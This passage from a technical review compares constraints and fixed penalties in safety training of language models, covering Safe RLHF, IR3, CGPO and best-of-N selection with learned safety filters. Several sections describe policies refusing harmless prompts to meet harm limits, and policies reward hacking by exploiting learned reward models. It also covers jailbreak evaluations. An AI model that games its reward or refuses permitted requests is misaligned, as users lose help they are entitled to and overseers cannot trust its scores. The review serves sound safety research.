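The comparison with ordinary PPO has a different problem. Moskovitz and colleagues gave PPO ten tuning runs, as many as they used to find the proxy points, but varied only the weights on the two rewards and kept the KL budget at 0.5. Under a fixed KL budget, multiplying both weights by the same number doesn't change the ideal policy. Four of the ten settings had equal weights, so the search covered only seven different ratios. The constrained methods, by contrast, used measurements of where the evaluation score peaked. Moskovitz and colleagues had found a similar peak when they plotted the evaluation score against KL divergence, but they report no search over KL budgets.

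A well-chosen KL budget might have closed much of the gap. In theory, staying as close as possible to the reference policy while meeting a reward floor leads to the same policy as a KL penalty with the right weights. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, a reward cap and a larger KL penalty had similar effects, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked like early stopping. Most of the benefit probably comes from limiting optimization at roughly the right point, whichever quantity is limited. Thresholds are most useful when there are several rewards, because each reward can have its own limit, while a KL budget sets a single limit for all of them.

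A cleaner experiment would keep the same threshold on the learned reward and change only the objective. One group of policies would be trained to stay close to the reference model, and another to maximize a real task reward, such as the share of software tests passed. Neither the GPT-2 experiment nor the retest included a separate task reward that could pull the policy away from the reference model.

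## Does a constraint beat a fixed penalty when the cost model is learned?

No experiment has yet shown that a constraint on a learned cost beats a carefully tuned fixed penalty. A constraint did better than seven fixed weights in the paper that introduced the approach, but a fixed penalty did better than that constraint in a later paper, and the closest thing to a direct test was nearly a tie. None of these comparisons scaled up the task reward, which is when a constraint should in theory have its main advantage.

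Results are also harder to interpret with a learned cost than with a simulator's exact count. A policy may satisfy the cost model while people still find its outputs harmful, so a fair comparison needs a judge other than the cost model used in training. It also needs a fixed penalty weight chosen as carefully as the constraint's limit.

### A cost model with a zero point

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the approach in *Safe RLHF*. They trained Alpaca-7B to be as helpful as possible while keeping a learned measure of harm below a limit.

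The annotators marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, detailed advice ranks above a refusal for helpfulness and below it for harmlessness. When annotators had to give a single overall preference, they agreed 62 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for helpfulness and 67 percent for safety.

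The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together. For a pair in which output a is more harmful than output b, training minimizes

−log σ(c(a) − c(b)) − log σ(ℓ(a) c(a)) − log σ(ℓ(b) c(b))

where c is the cost, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and the label ℓ is +1 for an unsafe output and −1 for a safe one.

The first term is the Bradley–Terry formula. The other two push the cost of unsafe outputs above zero and the cost of safe ones below it, so that a limit of zero marks the boundary between them, which rankings alone can't establish. A model trained without these two terms predicted only 55 percent of the safety labels correctly. With them, the first-round cost model correctly predicted about 96 percent of the labels and 74 percent of the rankings, compared with 70 percent of the rankings without them.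 In later rounds, which included deliberate attacks, label accuracy was about 85 percent.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* objects that the rankings can outweigh the labels. Suppose one safe response has a cost of −0.9, and annotators always rank a second safe response as slightly more harmful. Five responses give ten comparisons but only five labels, and the paper calculates that the second response would then get a cost of about +0.1, which counts as unsafe. But in the formula above, every comparison adds its own pair of label terms, so extra comparisons don't reduce the labels' relative weight. With equal numbers of ranking and label terms, the second response gets a cost of −0.45, halfway between the first response's cost and zero. The rankings still push the costs of safe responses towards the limit, but not past it in this example.

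### The multiplier and seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues wanted every output to have a cost of at most zero. They found this too difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning and limited the average cost instead. (*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* lists several successors, including one that replaces the average limit with a high-confidence guarantee.) Training uses a version of the primal-dual algorithm from the robot experiments, with this update for the multiplier:

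ln λ ← ln λ + αλ (average cost − limit)

Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive, but it also makes λ change slowly when it is small, because each update changes λ by roughly αλ² times the violation. For the same violation, λ rises a hundred times more slowly at 0.1 than at 1.

For comparison, Dai and colleagues used reward shaping, which trains policies on r − νc, where r is the helpfulness score, c is the learned cost and ν is a fixed weight of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. They measured how often each policy's responses beat Alpaca-7B's on helpfulness and on harmlessness. Training with the two lowest or three highest weights favored one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the policy trained with the multiplier improved more than either. Dai and colleagues don't say whether people or a model judged these comparisons. Their main evaluation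 used both GPT-4 and people, whose ratings mostly agreed.

The constraint did better here than theory predicts, because with exact training the best policy under an average limit can't beat every fixed weight on both learned scores at once. One possible explanation is that the right fixed weight was 3 or 4, which Dai and colleagues didn't try. Another is that the learned scores rank the policies differently than the judge does.

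The KL penalty may also have contributed. Written out, the constrained policy's update maximizes

r − λc − κ(1 + λ) × KL divergence

so a rising multiplier also holds the policy closer to the reference policy. The formula for the fixed-weight runs has no such adjustment. If those runs used the same κ throughout, the policies with large weights were freer to drift.

The constraint also didn't have to prevent overoptimization by itself. For every method, Dai and colleagues used a small human evaluation and learned scoring models to compare versions of the policy from different points in training, then chose one that had learned enough but was not yet overoptimized. This makes the comparison between methods fairer but leaves open how the constrained policy would have behaved if training had continued.

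### Changes between training rounds

The best-known result of Safe RLHF compares Alpaca-7B with the model produced after three rounds of training. Annotators judged 53 percent of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.5 percent of the final model's. The final model's lead in human ratings corresponds to winning about 89 percent of comparisons with Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 80 percent on harmlessness.

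Several things besides the policy changed between rounds. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model and added the successful prompts to the training set. Annotators labeled roughly 30,000 new pairs of responses each time, and Dai and colleagues trained new reward and cost models on them. They also lowered the cost limit from 0 to −3 after the first round and reduced the weight on a term that ties the model to its original training text.

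Any of these changes could have reduced harm without a constraint. Fresh comparisons alone helped a lot in the repeated-retraining experiments described earlier, where the policy simply maximized the learned reward. The right comparison would have been a fixed-weight policy trained for the same three rounds, but the paper doesn't report one. Its test of the seven weights seems to come from the first round, since the multiplier curve shown beside it does.

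The new limit of −3 also shows that a threshold needs tuning even when zero separates safe outputs from unsafe ones, because an average cost of zero still allows many unsafe outputs.

### A fixed penalty that beat the multiplier

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports the opposite result. Its penalty has a fixed weight λ and applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. Its cost model is a classifier trained on 2,500 responses labeled safe or unsafe, with no rankings.

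Human evaluators compared responses from the fixed-penalty policy and Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. For harmlessness, they preferred the fixed-penalty policy 677 times and Safe RLHF 455 times, with 40 ties. For helpfulness, the counts were 602 and 503, with 67 ties.

Both the penalty and the cost model changed, so the result can't show which one helped, and the paper leaves that question to future work. The tuning also favored the penalty this time, because the researchers tried several values of λ but kept the rest of Safe RLHF's training setup.

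A second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the penalty, because it uses the new cost model throughout. It compares a penalty weight that moves between 3 and 10 during training with a fixed weight of 30. With the moving weight, the policy improved on jailbreak prompts, but many of its responses to them stayed above the cost limit. With the fixed weight, every response fell below the limit, but many lost much of their helpfulness score.

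This is mostly a comparison between a weak penalty and a strong one. A multiplier should keep rising while the average cost is too high. Unsafe responses may have remained because the multiplier didn't have time to rise further, or because low costs on ordinary prompts kept the average within the limit. The outcome was also measured with the cost model used in training, which classified responses to 120 unseen jailbreak prompts as safe in 106 cases for the main fixed-penalty policy and 22 for Safe RLHF. People saw a smaller difference on the larger set of prompts, where the fixed penalty's win rate for harmlessness was 59 percent.

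The paper also guarantees that if the average helpfulness reward always lies between 0 and R, a penalty weight of at least R/ε keeps the average cost within ε of the limit at the optimum. With R = 10 and ε = 0.5, a weight of 20 is enough. The theorem as stated also allows rewards down to −R, which would double the required weight. The experiments used a moderate weight chosen by trial, without calculating R. The guarantee covers only the learned cost.

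### Removing, penalizing or constraining the same features

*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Its method repairs a policy that has already learned to exploit its reward model, and offers three ways to treat the part of the reward responsible for the exploit.

The method first reconstructs the reward from behavior. A network sees one response from the trained policy and four from the model before RLHF, and it learns to give the trained policy's response the highest score. A sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting a network's internal activity into more interpretable features, then breaks that score into a sum of contributions from each feature. The last step requires a set of known exploits, typically 100 to 500 examples. Features that contribute far more than usual to the score on these examples make up a "hacking" score, and the rest make up a "clean"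 score.

Beigi and colleagues then train the policy further in one of these ways:

- **Method A** maximizes the clean score and ignores the hacking score.
- **Method B** maximizes the clean score minus η times the hacking score, with a fixed η.
- **Method C** maximizes the clean score while a multiplier keeps the average hacking score below a limit, typically 10 to 20 percent of its original value.

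The tests covered three situations. In the first, a known gold reward model stood in for the true value. In the second, the reward model favored long answers, and in the third, it favored excessive caution.

| Training | Gold reward | Proxy minus gold reward | Win rate at equal length | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 3.52 | 1.86 | 50.0% | 23.4% | 89.8% |
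| Method A (remove) | 4.21 | 0.62 | 63.5% | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Method B (penalize) | 4.38 | 0.41 | 67.2% | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Method C (constrain) | 4.35 | 0.45 | 68.5% | 8.8% | 90.9% |

The constraint didn't beat the penalty. Method B was slightly ahead on four of these five measures. Method C had the higher win rate at equal length and also produced slightly fewer answers that were both longer and worse than an alternative. The differences are small and are reported without error ranges, and Beigi and colleagues rank the two methods as about equal. The measures are reasonably independent, since none is the hacking score that Method C constrains.

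Theory predicts a near tie. Method B is Method C with the multiplier fixed at η, so if the multiplier settles near η, both methods should find roughly the same policy. Beigi and colleagues don't report where it settled or any sweep of η or the limit. They prefer the constraint because it avoids tuning η, but someone still has to choose the limit, although a percentage of the original hacking score is probably easier to choose than a weight.

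Identifying the bad features mattered more than the choice between a penalty and a constraint. Method A gives the hacking score no weight, yet it achieved about 80 percent of Method B's improvement in gold reward. The remaining gap may arise because training starts from a policy that already exploits the reward, and a KL penalty keeps it close to that policy. Method A stops rewarding that behavior, but only the other two methods discourage it.

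All of this depends on knowing what the exploits look like. If the policy has also learned an exploit that isn't in the examples, the features of that exploit will probably stay in the clean score, which all three methods maximize.

### Constraints alongside a separate task

Safe RLHF and *IR3* train a model to maximize a learned score. *L3Ms* (2024), short for "Lagrange Large Language Models", instead trains a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate a large set of instructional conversations, while requiring its average scores from two learned reward models, for helpfulness and harmlessness, to reach chosen minimums.

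Its method replaces the multiplier with a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that becomes steep near the threshold. If a score clears its floor by a margin m, the weight on that score is

μ / (k × max(m, μ²))

where k is the number of constraints and μ is a setting that shrinks during training. With two constraints and μ = 0.1, a score that clears its floor by 1 point gets a weight of 0.05. At a margin of 0.1 the weight is 0.5, and at or below the floor it is 5. The weight depends on the current margin and not on accumulated violations, so it doesn't have a multiplier's delay, apart from a little smoothing in the estimate of the margin.

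Both the barrier and ordinary multipliers met the floors, but the multipliers overshot them, and the model then did slightly worse at its task. With both floors at 3, the task loss was 0.822 with multipliers and 0.814 with the barrier, compared with 0.805 for a model trained on the task alone. (These are presumably log perplexities. The paper calls them perplexities, but a perplexity can't be less than 1.) The differences are tiny compared with the variation in loss from one example to another, which was about 0.3.

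Learned multipliers were also extremely sensitive to the learning rate in the experiment. The experiment didn't include a fixed weight on the same two scores, and it measured success at meeting the floors with the same reward models it used as constraints in training. It therefore compares two ways to enforce a constraint and can't show whether either is better than a fixed penalty.

The same paper does have a good example of a goal that suits a constraint. To keep responses between 100 and 112.5 tokens on average, it sets one floor on length and another on negative length, which produced a mean of 104.8. In a weighted sum, the two terms would cancel if weighted equally, and would otherwise always favor longer responses or always favor shorter ones. Length is measured exactly, though, so the example provides no evidence about errors in a learned score.

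In *The Perfect Blend* (2024), Xu, Helenowski and colleagues at Meta used constraints to stop a policy from exploiting its reward model. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on chat, mathematics, coding, safety and other tasks. Their method, Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), gives each task its own reward model and judges, which pass or fail every response. Some judges are programs that run unit tests or compare a final answer with the correct one. Others are language models that check for factual errors, unsafe content or unnecessary refusals.

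One version of CGPO works as follows:

1. Use the reward model to estimate the probability that the response is better than a baseline response, as PAR does.
2. Replace that probability with 0 if any judge fails the response.
3. Reduce the reward as the response moves further from the reference policy, then update the policy.

This is a per-output constraint without a multiplier. It is also equivalent to a penalty that cancels the whole reward, so a failed response always scores lower than one that passes, before the adjustment for distance.

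Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 51 percent of the programming problems in MBPP and 15 percent of those in HumanEval. After training with ordinary PPO it solved less than 1 percent of each, while with CGPO it solved 63 and 76 percent. The PPO model could still program, since it solved 62 and 66 percent when the prompt included four worked examples. It may have started to write answers in a form that the tests couldn't run.

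PPO used a single merged reward model for every task, so that comparison mixes several differences. Xu and colleagues also ran CGPO without the judges, keeping everything else the same. Coding performance on prompts without worked examples then dropped sharply after about 180 of the 600 training steps, much as it had with PPO, which shows that the judges prevented the collapse.

The coding judge runs the code, however, so it supplies accurate information that the reward model lacks. A fixed penalty for failing the same tests would supply that information too, but Xu and colleagues didn't try one. Their experiment shows that adding a reliable check helps, but not whether the check has to be a constraint.

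### Tuning, judges and task pressure

The five studies differ in how fairly they treat the fixed penalty and in who judged the result.

| Study | Choice of fixed weight and limit | Main judge of the outcome | Task pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Seven widely spaced weights; limit adjusted after the first round | Not named for this comparison | Not varied |
| *Certifiable Safe RLHF* | Weight tuned; rival's setup kept | Human evaluators | Not varied |
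| Beigi and colleagues | No sweep of either | Gold reward, win rates and refusal counts | Not varied |
| *L3Ms* | Several limits; no fixed weight | The constrained reward models, plus task loss | Not varied |
| Xu and colleagues | No fixed weight on the judges' verdicts | Outside benchmarks | Tracked over 600 steps |

None of these comparisons varies both the penalty weight and the constraint threshold under the same training budget. A single fixed weight can easily be a poor choice, whereas the constrained method adjusts its weight during training. A fair comparison would count the runs used to choose the fixed weight, as well as those used to choose the threshold and the multiplier's step size.

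The gap in the last column is more serious. The main theoretical advantage of a constraint is that its multiplier can adjust to a stronger task reward. A study that trains every policy on the same task reward can't test this, however carefully it tunes the penalty weight.

Xu and colleagues come closest to varying the optimization pressure, because they tracked performance throughout training. Without judges, the reward model was useful at first but became harmful with longer training. But they did not test a version that gave the judges' verdicts a fixed weight, so we can't tell whether it would have held up over the same 600 steps.

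### Refusal as a cheap way to meet a limit

A policy can satisfy a limit on harm by refusing to answer, much as a simulated robot can avoid collisions by hardly moving. The cost model assigns refusals a low cost on almost any prompt. If the limit applies to the average cost, needless refusals could offset harmful answers to other prompts.

Safe RLHF's evaluation could easily miss needless refusals. Many of its test prompts came from the 14 harm categories or from deliberate attacks, where refusing is often right. The helpfulness ratings would reflect some of them, but the evaluation has no separate count of refusals of harmless requests.

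Xu and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake, using one classifier to count unsafe responses to adversarial prompts and another to count refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill the lights". The three versions of CGPO in the table used the same judges but updated the policy differently.

| Training | Unsafe responses | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3% | 16% |
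| PPO | 3% | 12% |
| CGPO, failed responses get zero reward | 5% | 4% |
| CGPO, imitate the best response that passes | 2% | 12% |
| CGPO, contrast the best passing response with the worst failing one | 1% | 24% |

The version with the fewest unsafe responses refused a quarter of the harmless prompts, and the version with the fewest refusals was the least safe. All three versions had the same constraints, so the optimization method determined whether the policy erred more often by giving unsafe responses or by refusing harmless prompts. Comparing the versions only on unsafe responses would have made the most evasive one look best.

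Excessive refusal can also occur without a constraint. In *IR3*, a policy trained to maximize a reward that overrated cautious language refused 23 percent of harmless prompts. Penalizing the features behind that language, including stock refusals and hedging, reduced the figure to 8 percent, and the policy refused slightly more of the harmful prompts.

The fixed-penalty policy in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* doesn't seem to have won by refusing more often. On XSTest, a set of 450 prompts designed to reveal exaggerated caution, human reviewers counted 221 correct answers to harmless prompts from the Safe RLHF policy and 225 from the fixed-penalty policy. The paper also reports that Safe RLHF's cost model classified only 18 of the Safe RLHF policy's answers as correct. A cost model that strict seems unlikely to have trained a policy that answers most harmless prompts, so the evaluation may not have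 used the model's intended zero point.

One remedy is to constrain refusals as well, as Xu and colleagues do for chat prompts with a false-refusal judge. Similarly, requiring a game character to reach its goal stopped it from satisfying its other constraints by doing nothing useful. But the false-refusal judge is also a learned model, trained to recognize refusals. A vague answer that neither helps nor openly declines could pass both this judge and the safety judge, leaving only the learned helpfulness score to discourage it.

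## Can strong selection exploit the errors of a learned filter?

Strong selection can exploit a learned filter's errors if the unsafe outputs that pass the filter tend to have the highest rewards. Searching through more candidates then makes the system more likely to return one of these outputs, and with enough candidates it almost always does. If the safe outputs tend to have the highest rewards, searching through more candidates makes failures rarer. The failure rate therefore depends on both the filter's accuracy and the reward that the system maximizes.

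A filter constrains each output separately, as in the five-option example, so harmless outputs can't offset harmful ones. The remaining danger is a false pass, a harmful output that the filter accepts.

In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto studied a simple system with a filter:

1. Sample N answers to a prompt from a fixed language model.
2. Discard every answer whose learned safety score is below a threshold.
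3. Return the remaining answer with the highest learned reward, or nothing if no answer remains.

The learned reward takes the place of the task reward here, and a larger N means more task pressure.

How often the system returns a false pass depends on contamination and amplification. Contamination is the share of false passes among the answers that pass the filter. Amplification is the change in that share when the system picks the answer with the highest reward. If 2 percent of the passing answers are false passes, picking one at random returns a false pass 2 percent of the time for any N, but picking the one with the highest reward can return a false pass much more often.

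### The bound for N candidates

Choose any reward level t. Let p_safe be the probability that a single sampled answer is safe, passes the filter and has a reward above t. Let p_false be the same probability for a false pass. If at least one false pass has a reward above t and no safe pass does, the system must return a false pass. The probability of this is

(1 − p_safe)^N − (1 − p_safe − p_false)^N

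The first term is the probability that no safe pass is above t. Subtracting the probability that no pass of either kind is above t leaves the cases in which only false passes are. This is a lower bound on the failure probability, because a false pass can also win in other ways. Swapping the two kinds of pass gives an upper bound:

1 − (1 − p_false)^N + (1 − p_safe − p_false)^N

Suppose 1 percent of sampled answers are false passes with a higher reward than any safe pass can get. If we set t to the highest reward a safe pass can get, p_safe is zero and the lower bound is 1 − 0.99^N.

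| Candidates | Minimum probability of returning a false pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

Safe answers usually have no such strict limit on their rewards. Suppose instead that p_false is 1 percent and p_safe is 0.1 percent at some t. With 100 candidates, the lower bound on the failure probability is 57 percent. With 1,000, it falls to 37 percent because a safe answer has probably exceeded t as well, so a useful bound needs a higher t. If false passes outnumber safe ones by ten to one above every high t, the failure probability levels off at ten in eleven as the number of candidates grows. If the ratio grows without limit as t rises, the false passes have the heavier upper tail, and the failure probability approaches 1.

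In the theorem, this condition uses a level t_N that changes with N. As N grows, the expected number of safe passes above t_N must shrink to zero, and the expected number of false passes above it must grow without limit.

Strong selection can exploit the errors of even a very accurate filter. For example, a model might give the same safe answer almost every time and an unsafe answer once in 1,000 samples. Suppose the filter passes both, and the reward model scores the unsafe answer slightly higher. The filter is wrong on only 0.1 percent of samples, but a system that picks the highest-scoring of 3,000 candidates has a 95 percent chance of returning the unsafe answer. Accuracy on ordinary samples is therefore weak evidence that a filter will remain reliable under strong selection.

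### A simulation with known errors

Wachi and colleagues first tested the theory in a simulation. Safe passes made up 39 percent of the answers and false passes 1 percent, and the filter correctly rejected the other 60 percent. The true reward was 0.8 for a safe pass and 0.2 for a false pass. The learned reward was the true reward plus bell-shaped noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe passes and 1.0 for false passes.

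With one candidate, 2.3 percent of the returned answers were false passes, close to the expected 2.5 percent. With 8,192 candidates, 99.96 percent were false passes, and the average true reward had fallen from 0.79 to 0.20.

A rough calculation shows why. Among 8,192 candidates, about 3,200 are safe passes and 82 are false passes. The largest of 3,200 noise values is typically about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the best safe pass scores about 0.8 + 3.6 × 0.2 = 1.5. The largest of 82 is only about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, but the standard deviation is five times as large for false passes, so the best false pass scores about 0.2 + 2.4 × 1 = 2.6.

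Increasing N alone didn't cause the failure. Picking a passing answer at random kept the failure rate near its starting level for every N. When both kinds of pass had a noise level of 0.2, the failure rate fell as N grew, reaching zero by N = 32. When the noise level for false passes was 0.6, the failure rate was 70 percent at N = 8,192.

### A test with two reward models

The language-model test used 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, generated 256 answers to each. The system kept the answers that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, rated at least 95 percent likely to be safe, then returned the one with the highest score from Beaver, the helpfulness reward model from Safe RLHF. The test counted an answer as unsafe if the classifier from the HarmBench benchmark labeled it unsafe, because true safety can't be observed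 directly.

Wachi and colleagues repeated the test with a different reward model, Skywork, and with a different filter, ShieldGemma. They also split the failures at N = 256 into two kinds. In some, no safe answer passed the filter, so the system could only return a false pass. In the others, at least one safe answer passed, but a false pass had a higher reward.

| Filter and reward model | Failures, N = 1 | Failures, N = 256 | No safe answer passed | A false pass outscored the safe answers |
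|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

The first two rows use the same answers, filter decisions and safety labels, so the contamination is identical. Only the reward model differs, and it determines whether more search raises or lowers the failure rate. The heavier upper tail of rewards belonged to false passes with Beaver and to safe passes with Skywork.

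The reward models' training probably explains the difference. Beaver learned from helpfulness rankings alone, which can place detailed help with a harmful request above a refusal. Skywork is a general preference model, and its training comparisons probably favored safe answers to such requests. If so, maximizing Skywork's score works partly as a second safety filter. The experiment measured the tails but didn't test this explanation.

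Many task rewards are likely to behave more like Beaver. For example, the share of software tests a program passes doesn't depend directly on whether the program is secure. If cutting corners on security makes the tests easier to pass, the insecure programs that the filter wrongly accepts will tend to have higher task rewards, and a harder search will favor them.

The rise from 9.1 to 13.4 percent is much smaller than the rise in the simulation, partly because the theorem applies to each prompt separately. More search helps on prompts where safe answers have the heavier tail, so the average over all prompts need not approach 100 percent.

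The failure rate also leaves out cases in which every answer failed the filter, so the set of prompts it covers changes with N. With ShieldGemma, such cases fell from 14 percent at N = 1 to 1 percent at N = 256. The prompts added at higher N are those on which the filter rejects most answers, and they may have more false passes. Any such effect would also appear if a passing answer were picked at random, but with Beaver, the failure rate rose further above that random baseline as N grew. A separate judge, GPT-5 mini, rated the answers on usefulness and safety together, and its ratings fell with N while Beaver's scores rose.

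### Limiting how far selection can concentrate

Another way to reduce amplification is to stop the system from concentrating on a few high-reward answers. Let π₁ be the distribution of answers that pass the filter and π₂ the distribution of answers that the system returns. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence between them is

χ² = Σ π₂(y)² / π₁(y) − 1

It is zero when the system picks a passing answer at random, and it grows as the system favors some answers over others. If f is the share of false passes among passing answers and f′ is their share among returned answers, then

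|f′ − f| ≤ √(χ² f (1 − f))

With f = 2.5 percent and χ² = 1, f′ can't exceed about 18 percent for any rewards and any N. Picking the answer with the highest reward has no such limit, because its χ² grows with the number of candidates. For n passing answers with no ties, χ² is (n − 1)² / (2n − 1), or roughly n/2. By n = 80, the bound allows every returned answer to be a false pass.

Wachi and colleagues propose constrained pessimistic sampling, which keeps χ² small. It clips rewards to a fixed range, drops answers whose reward is below a cutoff, and samples one of the rest with probability proportional to how far its reward exceeds the cutoff. The parameter β controls how strongly the method favors high rewards, and χ² is at most the width of the reward range divided by β.

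In the simulation, the range was 4. With β = 1, the failure rate stayed between 1.5 and 2.4 percent at every N, although the bound allowed up to 34 percent. With β = 0.02, where selection is close to picking the highest reward, the failure rate reached 15 percent at N = 8,192.

The bound prevents selection from raising the share of false passes far above f, but it also prevents selection from lowering that share far below f. With Skywork at N = 256, pessimistic sampling failed 8.7 percent of the time, compared with 6.8 percent for picking the highest reward. The method is therefore most useful when nobody knows which answers have the heavier reward tail, and it is less safe than picking the highest reward when the reward favors safe answers.

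### Limiting the average cost instead

A system can also limit the average learned harm score of the answers it returns. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues do this without retraining the language model. They sample several answers and return the one with the highest r − λc, where r is a learned helpfulness score and c is the harm score.

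They find λ in advance from 2,000 prompts with 20 sampled answers each. The average cost never rises as λ increases, so a binary search quickly finds the smallest λ that meets the limit. To allow for differences between these prompts and later ones, they repeat the search on 10,000 random resamples of the data and use a value near the top of the results.

The table shows several limits for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that chooses among 20 answers.

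| Limit on average learned cost | λ | Average learned cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.0 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.5 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.0 | No solution | – |

The method met every achievable limit on the learned cost. Near the lowest achievable cost, tightening the limit slightly required a huge increase in λ.

After calibration, r − λc penalizes cost with a fixed weight, so an answer with a very high helpfulness score can be selected even if its own cost is well above the limit. A filter would reject that answer and ignore cost differences among the answers that pass. Under r − λc, every point by which the cost model underestimates harm raises an answer's rank, so selection can exploit the errors of both models across their whole range.

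The right λ also depends on how many answers the method chooses among. Chittepu and colleagues advise against choosing among fewer answers than were used to calibrate λ, because λ would then be too large. Their reported tests of this selection method used 20 answers, so they don't show how a fixed λ would perform with thousands.

There is some doubt about whether the limit reduced actual harm. Two other learned models rated the answers at λ = 0.6 as much less harmful than those at λ = 0, but GPT-4o mini gave similar harmlessness ratings at λ = 0, 0.6 and 2. Chittepu and colleagues attribute the similar ratings to the judge, GPT-4o mini, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. However, the judge gave higher harmlessness ratings at higher λ for three methods that steer the model token by token. The learned cost may therefore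 have fallen by more than the actual harm.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) described the same kind of selection effect in decision analysis. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, they showed that choosing the option with the highest estimated value leads to disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to be chosen if its estimate happens to be too high.

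Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0 and each estimate has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who trusts that estimate will get 0.85 less than they expect, on average. With 100 such options, the average shortfall is about 2.5.

Real differences between the options reduce the effect, though more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives an average disappointment of 0.54, instead of the original 0.22, when the three true values are one standard deviation apart. At three standard deviations, it is 0.07.

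When the options are equally good, the only harm is disappointment. The harm is greater if a filter's largest errors belong to the worst options, as in the simulation with false passes. *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents search for better wing designs, describes the same problem in engineering. If an approximate model misses a design's failure, the search favors that design because its score includes no penalty for the failure.

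Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. In the usual version, noisier estimates move further. This could help in the simulation, because the scores of false passes are five times as noisy. But the system would need to recognize which scores are noisy, and the filter has already failed to distinguish the false passes from the safe ones.

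### Learned constraints in operations research

Operations researchers face a similar problem when a planning task includes a requirement that nobody can write as a formula. They train a model on past data, add it to the optimization problem as a constraint, and search for the best solution that satisfies that constraint.

*Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues, 2021) used this approach to plan food baskets for the World Food Programme. The baskets had to be nutritious, cheap and reasonably pleasant to eat. A learned model predicted palatability on a scale from 0 to 1, and the plan required a predicted score of at least 0.5. The data came from a simulator, so the true palatability of every basket was known.

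One of the models, a collection of decision trees, had a mean squared error of 0.006 on validation data, or a typical error of about 0.08. On 100 optimized baskets, its mean squared error was 0.250, a typical error of half the scale. Optimal solutions often lie at the extremes of what the constraints allow, where there is little data and predictions are poor.

Maragno and colleagues then restricted the search to the convex hull of the data, which contains every basket that is a weighted average of baskets in the dataset. The mean squared error fell to 0.017. Zhu and Burer (2024), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, describe several alternatives:

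- a box that keeps each variable within its observed range
- a slightly enlarged hull
- two kinds of outlier detector, which exclude points unlike the data

Their own version forms the hull from the inputs and the observed outcomes together. It usually made predictions at the chosen solution more accurate than the other restrictions did. *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026) uses the hull of the sample points used to fit its current model. If no point in the hull satisfies the learned constraint, it allows violations at a penalty.

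A strict hull wouldn't work for text. Zhu and Burer cite earlier work arguing that with 100 or more dimensions, new examples almost never fall inside the hull of old ones. The limit on unsupported tokens that Dai and colleagues used in training is a closer equivalent for language models. The χ² limit has a similar aim, but it restricts how often the system returns each kind of answer without excluding any region.

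### Safety margins and the solutions that optimizers choose

One possible remedy is to add a safety margin using conformal prediction. A developer measures the model's errors on random held-out examples and sets a margin that covers, say, 90 percent of them. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) builds such margins into the optimization problem.

Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, show why this can fail. Suppose u and v each lie between 0 and 1, and the true requirement is u + v ≤ 1. A learned constraint ignores u and requires only v ≤ 1, so its error at any point (u, v) is u. A margin of 0.9 covers the error at 90 percent of random points and tightens the constraint to v ≤ 0.1. An optimizer that maximizes both u and v then always returns (1, 0.1). The error there is 1, which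 exceeds the margin, so the point violates the true requirement.

The problem also appeared in simulations of two chemical plants and a water network. The margin covered about 90 percent of random inputs, as intended, but it barely changed how often the optimizer's solutions broke the true constraint.

| Simulation | Violations without a margin | Violations with a margin |
|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
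| Williams–Otto chemical plant | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Hanoi water network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

In 30 further runs on the two chemical plants, the margin's coverage of the chosen solutions fell as low as 17 percent. Closeness to the constraint's boundary explained only part of this, since random points equally close to it had better coverage in almost every run. When Thind and colleagues added a term that pulled the optimizer away from the boundary, coverage recovered, reaching 100 percent in 28 of the 30 runs. The margin therefore failed mainly when the objective pushed hard against the constraint.

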